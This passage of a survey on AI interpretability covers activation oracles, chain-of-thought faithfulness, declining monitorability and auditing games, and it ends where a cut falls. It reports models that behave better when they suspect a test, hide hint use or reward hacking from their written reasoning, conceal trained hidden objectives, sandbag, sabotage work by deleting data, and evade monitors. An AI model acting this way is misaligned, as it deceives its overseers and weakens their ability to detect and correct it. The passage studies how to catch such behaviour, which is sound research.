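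These errors would matter less if a translator could indicate when it was unsure. Confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on a similar secret-word task. The oracles' ratings of their own confidence, from 0 to 100, were useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong.

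Asking the same question twenty times, with some randomness in the answers, worked much better. In one case where the secret was "blue", an oracle rated both a correct and an incorrect answer at 100 percent, but it gave the correct answer in 75 percent of its repeated attempts and the incorrect one in 10 percent.

Scoring a fixed list of 20 candidate words worked better still. Accuracy for the weakest oracle rose from about 22 to 59 percent, because generic answers such as "secret" and "password" no longer competed with the real word. For every oracle, at least 90 percent of the answers in the more confident half were correct. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list and would have to rely on repeated questions instead. Torrielli and colleagues didn't study NLAs, but checking which claims recur across neighbouring tokens relies on a similar idea.

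### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The strongest evidence that NLA descriptions can reveal something true that a model hasn't said concerns whether the model suspects it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did. Developers mainly detect this suspicion when the model writes it down, so they miss cases where it doesn't.

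In one test, Anthropic checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can observe what Opus believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for changes that should make the belief stronger or weaker and checked whether the NLA's output changed accordingly. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. An AI grader counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test or benchmark. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the AI grader agreed with them on 97 percent.

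They first compared tests with real use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4 percent) from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, no transcript contained any written suspicion. Rates just above 5 percent are weak evidence of a difference from real use, because two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent.

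The comparison is also weakened because the verbalizer is a version of Opus, so it may itself recognise that an activation comes from test-like material. Some descriptions named the benchmark, as in "Consistent with swebench task format". Such a description could reflect the target's suspicion or the verbalizer's own inference from the subject matter.

The team therefore also changed the activations directly. They found a direction for "being tested" in much the same way as in the experiment on Sonnet 4.5, and added or subtracted it while Opus worked through six evaluations. Adding the direction raised the NLA measure on all six, and subtracting it lowered the measure. The six included two question-and-answer benchmarks on which Opus never wrote about being tested. The experiment shows that the verbalizer responds to this direction in the activations, and not just to the topic. But because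 the team altered the activations, the experiment doesn't show how often Opus represents being tested when they are unaltered.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a formal chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just run the experiment and wanted help with the result. The NLA measure was lower or unchanged on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The verbalizer's guesswork could also produce this result, since the rewritten prompts look less like tests to any reader. Guesswork is a harder way to explain the experiment that changed the activations, and together the three experiments are reasonable evidence that the measure responds to how strongly Opus suspects a test.

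They don't show that the measured percentage is accurate. Suppose 1 percent of the tokens in every transcript would produce a description that mentions a test. With 50 tokens per transcript, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, so the method would count about 39 percent of transcripts as aware. For the same model, it would count about 10 percent with 10 tokens and about 87 percent with 200. A reading of 20 percent doesn't mean Opus believed it was being tested 20 percent of the time. Comparisons between two versions of a test avoid this problem if the method samples both in the same way.

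The NLA measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, it detected suspicion less often than Opus wrote about being tested, partly because the written suspicion took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. The descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either, and the team can't yet explain why.

A simpler method would be to ask Opus afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but point out that Opus could reread the whole transcript and notice clues it had missed at the time, or answer dishonestly. They speculate that a verbalizer is less able to add its own inferences because it receives only one activation at a time.

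## The reasoning a model writes out

The easiest explanation to obtain is one the model writes itself. If a user asks a language model to think step by step, it writes a chain of thought before its answer. Developers also train "reasoning models" to do this unprompted, often for thousands of words. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter might write that the third side is √(5² + 12²) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. Anyone who knows the Pythagorean theorem can check this without access to the model's activations or a second model to translate them.

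The check shows that the answer is right, but it doesn't show that the model reached it by this route.

### How the text relates to the computation

A model chooses each word of its reasoning the same way it chooses any other word, and nothing forces those words to describe what its layers did. After adding two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1, but its activations showed no sign of this. A chain of thought, however, comes before the answer, so the model's attention steps can draw on it while computing the answer. The text may therefore be part of the computation, or it may make no difference to the answer, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

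Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must affect the answer, so changing a length from "13 cm" to "14 cm" should change the perimeter the model calculates. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on something else, such as a memorised solution. The text must include every critical cause of the answer. The reasoning must also be sound. This last requirement doesn't fit well with the others, because a model could describe its own bad reasoning accurately, as Barez and colleagues partly concede.

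Models often fail the first requirement. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. In other cases, a model writes down a wrong intermediate result and later uses the right one without comment. For example, it might write that the triangle's third side is 16 cm but then add the correct value, 13, so a reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

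Barez and colleagues attribute this partly to the redundant pathways inside language models. A written argument has to present its steps one at a time, so it usually omits some of these pathways.

### Planting a hint

Researchers most often test for such omissions by planting a cue that they know will influence the model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out a typical version. A model first answers a multiple-choice question normally. It then gets the same question with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours C. If the answer changes to C, the researchers count the hint as having influenced it, and they look for the hint in the written reasoning. The score is

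faithfulness rate = (answers that switched to the hint, with the hint acknowledged) / (all answers that switched to the hint)

If 200 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of them, the rate is 25 percent. The hint plays the same role as the postcode in the bank's lending model, but here the researchers know it mattered because they added it and the answers switched.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used a subtler cue, reordering the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

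Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 percent of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

Young's study is much larger, covering 12 models with downloadable weights, 498 questions and more than 41,000 runs. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases where the hint was in words, and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

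These figures are higher than Chen's, but they don't show that models have become more faithful. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8 percent, almost twice Chen's figure for a model of the same name. Young suggests that the gap comes from more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

The choice of judge alone can change the result. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, it counted 53.9 percent of cases as faithful. A second procedure, which first searched for phrases like "the professor said", counted 97.3 percent. Reasoning in which the professor is mentioned but the answer is presented as independent could be counted as faithful by the second procedure but not by the main judge.

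Comparisons within one study are safer, because the method stays the same. In Young's results, models acknowledged hints least often (35.5 percent of the time) when the hint said they had given that answer before, and most often (79.4 percent) when it said the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The higher rate may offer an overseer looking for misconduct only limited reassurance. Young recounts that Chen and colleagues also studied models that learned during training to exploit hints for a higher score, and those models mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

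Someone who sees only the final answer would usually miss the hint. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning passages but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, although a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

### What an omission proves

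In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the planted-hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. No short text could list everything that affected an answer, so leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest false.

They tested three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hint test classified at least 80 percent of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then replaced each of these chains with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20 percent of the chains, and in one setting it changed for 60 percent. The text of those chains had therefore contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

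They also asked each question many times, with some randomness, and estimated the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, the chance was close to 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B but below 50 percent for the other two models. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or a visual mark, which suggests those omissions have another cause.

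The 90 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a low rate of mention per attempt could produce it. If each attempt had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 percent. This would help an investigator who can rerun a question, but someone reading a single chain of thought would still see no mention of the hint 87 percent of the time.

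Their last argument is that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. They used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the text from the part that bypasses it, and found that some of the effect passes through the text. For example, a hint favouring C might lead the model to write down facts that support C, which might then lead it to answer C. The text would be a cause of the answer, but a reader wouldn't learn why the model had picked those facts.

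Barez and colleagues accept that the test can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous. How much an omission matters depends on what the reader needs. A student checking the triangle can ignore it, but an auditor looking for a hidden influence needs the omitted information.

### When the working has to be on the page

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought, by itself, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They worry that many researchers rely on it anyway. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique and found that 21.7 percent relied on the written reasoning as an account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did. They want anyone who presents a chain of thought as an explanation to test whether it is faithful and report the result, but they don't propose that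 people stop reading it.

The main reply is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing. A model with 40 layers can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a word. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from it. The text is then part of the computation, and an overseer who reads it sees some of the actual working. Barez and colleagues take this reply seriously and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

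This helps explain why the planted-hint results look so bad. Copying a letter from a hint takes no working, so the model can do this without writing anything about it. Planning a long piece of misconduct might take a lot of working. The hint test therefore measures faithfulness in a situation where, by this argument, we should expect little of it, and its results may not carry over to harder tasks.

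*Monitoring Monitorability* gives the reply some support. In practical settings, monitors that read the chain of thought detected misbehaviour better than monitors that saw only a model's actions, and longer reasoning was usually more informative. The paper found that frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

But models can also benefit from written text without using its meaning. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which adding meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, let models solve problems they had failed without it. Each extra token gives the model another position at which to compute. Better performance with a chain of thought therefore doesn't prove that the model relied on the words' meaning.

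A model's written reasoning may be useful for oversight even if it leaves much out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. They warn that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

### More reasoning without writing

By late 2026, several groups had evidence that models need to write down less of their reasoning than before. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill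 and colleagues, 2026).

One of AISI's tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond problems of about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and the test doesn't measure how often Astra works without writing in ordinary use. But the reply to Barez and colleagues depends on tasks being too hard to do without writing, and this is true of fewer tasks than before. AISI also found that recent models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when told to, and at avoiding detection by monitors.

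OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes. It links reasoning without writing to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. One plausible reason for the link is that predicting text sometimes requires solving a problem on the spot. If a training text states the triangle's two sides and then its perimeter, the model has to work out "30" before the number appears, with nowhere to write the steps.

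OpenAI also found that later stages of training can make models better at following instructions about what their reasoning shows. It treats both abilities as imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning improve together, and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. If the link is causal, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because lower perplexity is what the first stage of training aims for.

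A model's architecture may also make its reasoning harder to follow. According to draganover, Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times and so can take more steps before each word. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, notes that OpenAI disputes a report that a new technique may have made Astra's reasoning less transparent. OpenAI does say that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says this was unintended.

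Training can also make the reasoning that remains less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any released model, that exposed the written reasoning to training pressure, and looked for reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions also rose by 26 percent. If those signs track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

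In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from whatever assigned the score, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Developers may be able to prevent this particular loss by doing the same, but that wouldn't stop models from solving harder problems without writing anything down.

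## Tests with a known answer: hidden behaviours and changed prompts

Researchers can measure whether a translated activation or a written chain of thought helps its reader, as long as they ask questions whose answers they already know. In an auditing game, they train a hidden behaviour into a model and see whether investigators find it. In a counterfactual prediction test, they edit a prompt, record how the model's behaviour changes, and see whether a reader who hasn't seen the result can predict the change. Tools that read activations have helped in some auditing games but did not help in a large prediction test from 2026.

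### A model trained to exploit its grader

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models make mistakes that a chatbot can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues based an auditing game on this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same game, describe how the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, got its hidden objective. The first stage of training used text that included fabricated documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 biases that all reward models share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these biases when it talked to users, and to hide that it was doing so.

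In conversation, this model adds chocolate to unlikely recipes and asks users for tips. To win, investigators must discover that a single motive explains these quirks: the model does whatever it believes reward models score highly. Three of the four human teams found this motive, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that success in earlier work on this game depended on access to the training data, where an investigator could find the Oxford documents.

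People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore describes AI agents that play it. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data found the motive in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. The rate rose to 42 percent when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings.

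Those agents benefited from a sparse autoencoder only when it was trained on the same data as the target. They failed with an autoencoder whose training text left out the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating data. If so, an auditor looking for a motive that no document states would gain little from it.

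### Finding the motive without the training data

To remove this advantage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder only on generic text. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original game, investigate the target with different sets of tools. An AI grader counted a report as a win if it established that the target contained knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon.

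Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time, while agents without one won less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it contained chocolate, and ran the NLA over the response. Some of the NLA's descriptions referred to the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected this quirk to the others.

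This is a real improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85 percent of the time. The researchers also had an advantage that an ordinary auditor would lack, because they read activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLA explanations for a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models, so an auditor who didn't know which layer to read might have missed the motive.

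The NLA also began as a copy of the target, whose training had included the Oxford documents. Some descriptions named the Oxford study even for a prompt as general as "What is your hidden goal?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training drew out knowledge already present in the target's weights. If so, a mention of reward models may come from the verbalizer's weights and not from the activation. An auditor could still use the mention to win the game, but could not rely on it to tell whether the motive influenced a particular answer.

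When agents could search the training data, the NLA's benefit depended on which data they had. With only the first-stage text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, so the NLA added nothing. With all the training data, they did worse than with the first-stage text alone, because they assumed the problem came from the later stage and mostly searched there, and the NLA raised their win rate. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of separate quirks they found in any of these conditions.

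### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Results from one target model may depend on its peculiarities, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

To install each behaviour, the team trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The first used only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The second, called KTO, also penalised answers that did. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of installing them and two ways of training against confession gives the 56 models.

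The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs.

The best tools used a helper model to write many varied inputs, ran the target on all of them, and gave the investigator the results, without looking inside the target. In the most successful version, the target continued raw text outside the usual chat format, and the investigator succeeded 58 percent of the time.

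Tools that read or altered activations helped only with some targets. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On conversation-trained models with the same training against confession, they made almost no difference. On models trained with KTO, the investigator did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with these tools.

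An investigator can do worse with an extra tool because it has to decide what to do with the output. One tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest, but the target then often admitted to faults it didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

In other cases, the tool supplied good evidence but the investigator failed to use it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces relevant evidence without improving the investigation.

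Sometimes the evidence did help the investigator. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In the document-trained version with the weaker training against confession, the investigator discovered this in one run out of 16 using chat alone. With features from a sparse autoencoder, several of which concerned AI governance, it knew what to ask about and succeeded in 8 runs. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. The helper-model tools did as well or slightly better, with 15 successes for two of them, so in this case examining the model's internals had no clear advantage over sending it more varied inputs.

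### Behaviours that nobody planted

Earlier tests of counterfactual simulatability mostly used planted hints, but a planted behaviour may be easier to find than an ordinary fault. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore tested it on naturally occurring behaviours.

For the main evaluation, their procedure, CHIVE, began with 4,714 prompts, about nine in ten of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The target model answered each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers, looked for unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30 percent of them, and wrote a yes-or-no question to detect it. Opus then edited the prompt, collected 30 new answers, and measured the new rate with the same question. It usually ran 10 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour, including some meant to refute plausible explanations.

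One prompt asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns

floor(random × max) + min

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the product lies between 0 and 10, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma said the results ran from 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers.

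Opus renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic. The mistake then appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. It appeared in 57 percent with the names "upper" and "lower", and in 20 percent with "range" and "offset". Gemma apparently relied on what the names suggest, although the function doesn't use "max" as a maximum.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into test questions by writing claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points, labelled it false if the change was at most 15, and discarded the rest. Renaming the parameters lowered the error rate from 87 to 3 percent, so that claim is true. Removing all the surrounding code raised the rate only to 93 percent, so a claim about that edit would be false. Asking Gemma to look for bugs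 lowered the rate from 87 to 43 percent, a change of 44 points, so a claim about that edit would be discarded.

The labels thus come from measurements and don't depend on whether Opus explained the behaviour correctly. This is a strength, because Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong. They also used AI judges to remove claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that didn't recur.

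### No improvement from reading activations

The reader in this test was another AI, mainly Claude Opus 4.8. It received the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the target's activations. Each call put one question to an activation oracle, or returned the output of an NLA or a sparse autoencoder at up to 32 positions.

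The score is the probability that the reader rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with readers from three companies:

| Reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
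| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any reader's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's considerably. Opus also gained nothing from the tools when the target was Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues tried more tool calls, more positions and different instructions, and left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to optimise the prompts and settings, but none of this helped. The result was the same when they restored the claims that the judges had removed, and when they tested Qwen with its written reasoning switched on.

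The tools did affect the readers' answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16 percent of the claims where the edit mattered and 10 percent of those where it didn't. Most of these changes were to predicting no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent where the edit mattered and rose from 74 to 81 percent where it didn't. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The main problem seems to be that the tools described things without connecting them. In the randomNum case, the claim already mentions the parameter names and the mistake, so a description that mentions both adds little. The reader needs to know whether the names cause the mistake. An AI judge searched the NLA text for explicit statements of such a causal link. It found one for 3 (0.6 percent) of the 479 claims it examined in which the edit had changed the behaviour. Reading the NLA's output at every position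 in the conversation raised the figure only to 1.2 percent.

Vaguer clues were more common. The judge found at least one for 47 percent of the true claims, but also for 30 percent of the false ones. Adding these clues to predictions made from the conversation improved the score by 0.001, so they seem mostly to repeat what a careful reader could already see.

Such clues can also mislead. In one conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, and xqc is one. The reader concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour. Without the NLA, the reader had leaned towards the right answer.

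### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to the difference between implanted and natural behaviour. Training a model narrowly on one quirk can leave traces unrelated to the current prompt. If an NLA's output mentions reward models while the target is writing a recipe, an investigator has an obvious lead. In the randomNum case, the cause is two words in the prompt, visible to every reader, and nothing in the activations seems out of place.

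This explanation fits the rest of the evidence fairly well. It accounts for why the usefulness of activation tools in *AuditBench* changed with the training method. It also fits one of the few cases in which an NLA helped with a natural behaviour, by pointing to a cause that was not visible in the conversation. Gemma had misexplained code produced by a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from a finished program. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned a stock phrase about preventing compiler optimisation and never mentioned decompilers. The reader correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised an association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding code.

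If this is right, the null result applies most directly to behaviours whose cause is in the prompt. CHIVE selects for these because it can use only behaviours that change when the prompt is edited. The result may not apply to a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, or to a fault left by bad training data. Karvonen and colleagues still regard failure on these easier questions as a bad sign for harder ones, where nobody can check the answer by changing the prompt.

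The rules of the two tests also differ. An auditing agent that reads a feature about AI governance can ask the target about AI laws and see how it responds. A reader in CHIVE can inspect activations but can't change them or the prompt. The researchers had to forbid changes, since anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment and read off the answer. The ban makes the test fair, but it stops the reader from testing doubtful clues and rules out steering and swapping activations, which are among the better ways of finding causes inside a network.

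A tool might also be good at suggesting explanations but poor at choosing between them. Auditing games reward suggesting explanations, whereas in CHIVE the explanation is supplied and the task is to judge whether it is correct. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors lack suggestions. They took four odd behaviours that NLAs had helped to explain, including the couplet about the rabbit, described each without its cause, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. But the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier, and four cases are too few to show how often models can guess correctly.

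The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with the clear benefits they see in auditing games, but in *AuditBench* the average benefit was modest and limited to some of the models, and in the NLA study sparse autoencoders didn't help. In both kinds of test, it is hard to improve on an AI reader that has plenty of ordinary text from the model.

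Attribution graphs might still do better, because they draw causal links between features, which the NLA text lacked. CHIVE tested only tools that read activations, so it didn't cover attribution graphs.

Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, left out explanations. They removed parts of a prompt one at a time, reran the target model ten times for each removal, and trained a copy of it to predict the effects from a single example of its written reasoning. The trained copies were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning as ordinary text. The written reasoning therefore contains information about the model's behaviour that ordinary reading misses. But the copies output only a score for each part of the prompt, which helps predict behaviour without giving a person any reasons for it.

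Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to judge claims about themselves, and these models were about as accurate as Opus 4.8. Llama 3.1 8B, when trained on claims about Qwen3-8B, did as well as Qwen trained on the same claims, and Qwen likewise matched Llama on claims about Llama. The models had evidently learned from the examples and not from special access to their own workings. In Li and colleagues' test with planted hints, which used the same two models, self-explanation had worked better, and the reason for the difference is unknown.

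### Most of the readers were AIs

In the NLA study, *AuditBench* and CHIVE, the readers were language models, and other language models graded their answers or wrote the questions. These tests therefore show what helps an AI use an explanation, and are weaker evidence about what helps people.

AI readers are practical for experiments because researchers can start hundreds of them from the same point, change one tool, and measure the difference. But Anthropic warns that although its agents make some of the same mistakes as human auditors, they also fail in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation. It therefore draws no confident conclusions about which tools would help a person. In *AuditBench*, agents ignored the basic tool for continuing raw text in two thirds of the runs where they had it. A person who had chosen to learn the tool would probably have tried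 it.

An explanation can also help one reader and harm another. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour in open-ended text, then gave the explanations to other models of different abilities. Weaker models predicted the effects of edits better with the explanations. The strongest did worse with them, because they already predicted well from the conversation, and the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. A person who can't follow the code in the randomNum script might gain from an explanation that is useless to Opus, but might also be less able to notice when it is false.

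Tests with human auditors have been small. The original game had four teams. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another test, on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. Access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) compared an automated audit with one that included a person. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model and wrote a report. A team member who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

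The human auditor classified all five models correctly, finding the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, even though the agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually. Those flags got lost when it combined thousands of results, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

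This result comes from one expert, and the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing. The evidence was the models' outputs and actions, so the result doesn't show whether he would use an NLA better than an agent does. But it shows that a person and an AI can reach different verdicts from the same material, which is a reason to test interpretability tools on the people who will use them.

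## Audits of released models and investigations of incidents

Researchers running an auditing game can check an explanation against what they planted in the model. Developers examining a new model before release and investigators trying to explain an incident have no known answer, so they have to test explanations against other evidence, such as training data or the effect of changing a prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe three cases in which Anthropic used NLAs to audit its own models, with considerably varying independent support.

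### A reply in Russian

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka, and Opus replied in Russian. Russian appeared in the NLA's descriptions before the word "vodka", which someone reading only the transcript might blame for the switch. The descriptions suggested that Opus had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was really Russian, and had become fixated on the idea.

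The team replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and Opus still replied in Russian. They then counted the languages named in the NLA's descriptions of five transcripts in which Opus had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions named the right language well before Opus used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not just naming foreign languages at random. But all five transcripts contained a switch, so the count doesn't show whether similar mentions occur when Opus continues in English.

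The signal appeared before any plausible cue, so the team suspected a fault in the training data. If prompts had been translated from Russian into English but their answers left in Russian, a model trained on many such pairs would learn to guess the original language from any traces left in the translation. The team later found such pairs in the training data.

Reading a training file doesn't require trusting an NLA, so this discovery is strong evidence that the fault existed, and the fault closely fits the behaviour. Retraining the model without the bad examples would directly test whether they caused the behaviour. The claim that Opus "suspected" something about the user is still an interpretation, because a learned association between certain English phrasings and Russian replies could produce the same behaviour and much the same descriptions. The distinction matters little to the developer,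 who would fix the problem by correcting the data in either case.

### The tool that returned 492

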